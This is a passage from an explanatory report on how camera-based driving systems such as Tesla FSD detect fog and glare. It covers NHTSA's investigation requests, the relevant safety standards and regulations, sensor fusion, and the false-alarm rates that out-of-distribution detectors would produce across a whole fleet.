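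| Correct detections, misses and false alarms, with thresholds | How reliable each version of the software is | 12 August |
| Reasons for the 2024 change to the alert | Whether Tesla considered that drivers might overlook it | 12 August |
| Software version, speed, alerts and video for each crash | Whether the software detected the problem in time | 23 September |
| Driver alerts and the confidence level that triggers each one | How certain the software must be before it warns | 23 September |
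| Changes made to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking | Whether they caused more misses | 23 September |

Even with complete error counts, researchers would need to know how Tesla chose and labelled the test images to compare the counts with those of other detectors. If many of the images showed dense fog, the detection rate could be high even if the software missed lighter fog that still hides distant cars. False alarms would look rare as a percentage if most of the images showed clear weather.

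NHTSA also asked Tesla for its total monthly mileage in each driving mode. Those figures would help calculate an overall crash rate for FSD, but not a rate for fog or glare, because NHTSA didn't ask for mileage broken down by visibility.

The public may never see the most useful answers, because Tesla can ask the agency to treat information as confidential and submit a redacted version for publication. Federal crash records also contain redactions, and Hill and Parkinson (2026) say in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that these raise questions about what the public can learn from the records. The agency lists public report numbers for only seven of the nine visibility crashes.

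The investigation appears to still be open in December 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it in the present tense, and no later recall, closing decision or published answer from Tesla has been found. The article also reports that a Tesla hit a parked police car in California on 13 October. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

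### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the main international standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or performance isn't adequate for the situation. A camera blinded by low sun is an example, since no part has broken. Developers have to identify such triggering conditions, assess the risk and reduce it, for instance by improving the sensors or restricting where and when the system can operate. They also have to look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. The standard doesn't prescribe a type of detector or a maximum detection delay.

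ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for systems that use artificial intelligence. It covers choosing training data, testing the system, and monitoring it after release. An OOD detector could form part of a developer's safety case under either document, but the developer would have to justify the detector's error rates. Neither document is itself a law.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a system to have strategies for detecting and compensating for weather or other conditions that shorten its sensors' range. For example, the system can slow down, return control to the driver or refuse to switch on. The regulation also counts bad weather among the unplanned events that call for a handover as soon as the system detects them.

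If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins a manoeuvre such as a controlled stop. At 100 km/h, it travels 278 metres in that time and has to keep driving safely in the weather that prompted the request. The system therefore needs to detect the problem well before the weather makes driving impossible.

The regulation refers to detection range, not to the training data. Engineers can measure range on a test track by placing a target car in artificial fog and recording the distance at which the system detects it. They can then set a speed at which the automated vehicle can stop within that distance. NHTSA asked Tesla for similar figures, including the maximum distances for detecting and classifying objects in fog, smoke and glare. Engineers can't convert an unfamiliarity score into a safe speed in this way.

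UN Regulation No. 157 doesn't apply to FSD in the United States, which has not joined the agreement behind it. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the federal regulator can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A separate UN regulation, No. 171, covers driver-assistance systems, in which the driver remains responsible throughout.

### Cars with lidar and radar

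Some operators use several kinds of sensor so that they depend less on cameras. Waymo's robotaxis have 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Fog and spray scatter lidar's beams. Radar penetrates fog and dust better than lidar but gives a coarser picture.

Combining different types of sensors provides another way to detect poor visibility. If radar and lidar both locate a car 80 metres ahead but the camera software does not, the disagreement suggests a problem with the camera, even if the image looks familiar. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but the same fog or glare may affect every camera.

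The comparison can fail when radar produces false echoes from metal objects beside the road or when heavy rain degrades several sensors at once. A fault in one sensor may also go unnoticed on an empty road until another car appears, because there are few vehicles to compare.

The number of sensors doesn't show how well Waymo's cars detect bad weather, at what point they slow down or when the company suspends service. It also doesn't prove that adding radar to a Tesla would have prevented any of the nine crashes. However, NHTSA has asked for more information about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of camera-only detection.

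### Do the results carry over to current systems?

Most published numbers from small steering networks, such as alarm thresholds and delays counted in images, don't apply to other systems because they depend on one detector and its training images.

Current systems also make different errors. NHTSA describes FSD as projecting a path from what its cameras detect, including vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals. If such a system keeps track of objects and its planned path over time, it may get through half a second of glare more safely than DAVE-2, which computes each command from a single image. Longer glare can still cause it to lose track of a vehicle, and bad weather impaired newer planners in the GraphWorld tests. A detector for these systems needs to monitor the positions of other vehicles and the planned path as well as the steering.

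A large fleet can also collect training data in downpours, snow and low sun across many countries, so fewer weather conditions will be entirely new to the network. A larger share of the remaining failures may then come from unusual combinations of conditions, or from views in which important objects are hidden. The simulator tests of heavy rain or high brightness are little evidence of how well a detector would recognize these cases.

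The limits on timing carry over because they depend on the car's speed, not on the design of its network. The problem that neighbouring video frames largely repeat one another also carries over.

False alarms matter more when a detector runs on a whole fleet. In a post quoted in NHTSA's July letter, Tesla claimed that its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 16,700 hours of driving. If every car ran a detector that raised one false alarm every 100 hours, the fleet would have about 167 false alarms in those 3.5 minutes. The familiar episodes in Cai and Koutsoukos's test of real images lasted less than 17 minutes in total, far too short to measure a rate of one false alarm every 100 hours.

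The systems on the road also change faster than investigators can evaluate them. At least four of the nine Tesla crashes happened before the preliminary evaluation opened in October 2024. By 30 November 2026, a Deutsche Bank analyst was discussing version 15 of FSD, which seemed to be limited at first to newer Model Y cars, with a wider release planned for December (dpa-AFX, *DEUTSCHE BANK RESEARCH stuft Tesla auf 'Buy'*, 2026). A crash with an older version may reveal a weakness that Tesla has since fixed or one that remains. Investigators could check by running both versions on the recorded camera data from each crash and comparing when each detects the loss of visibility.
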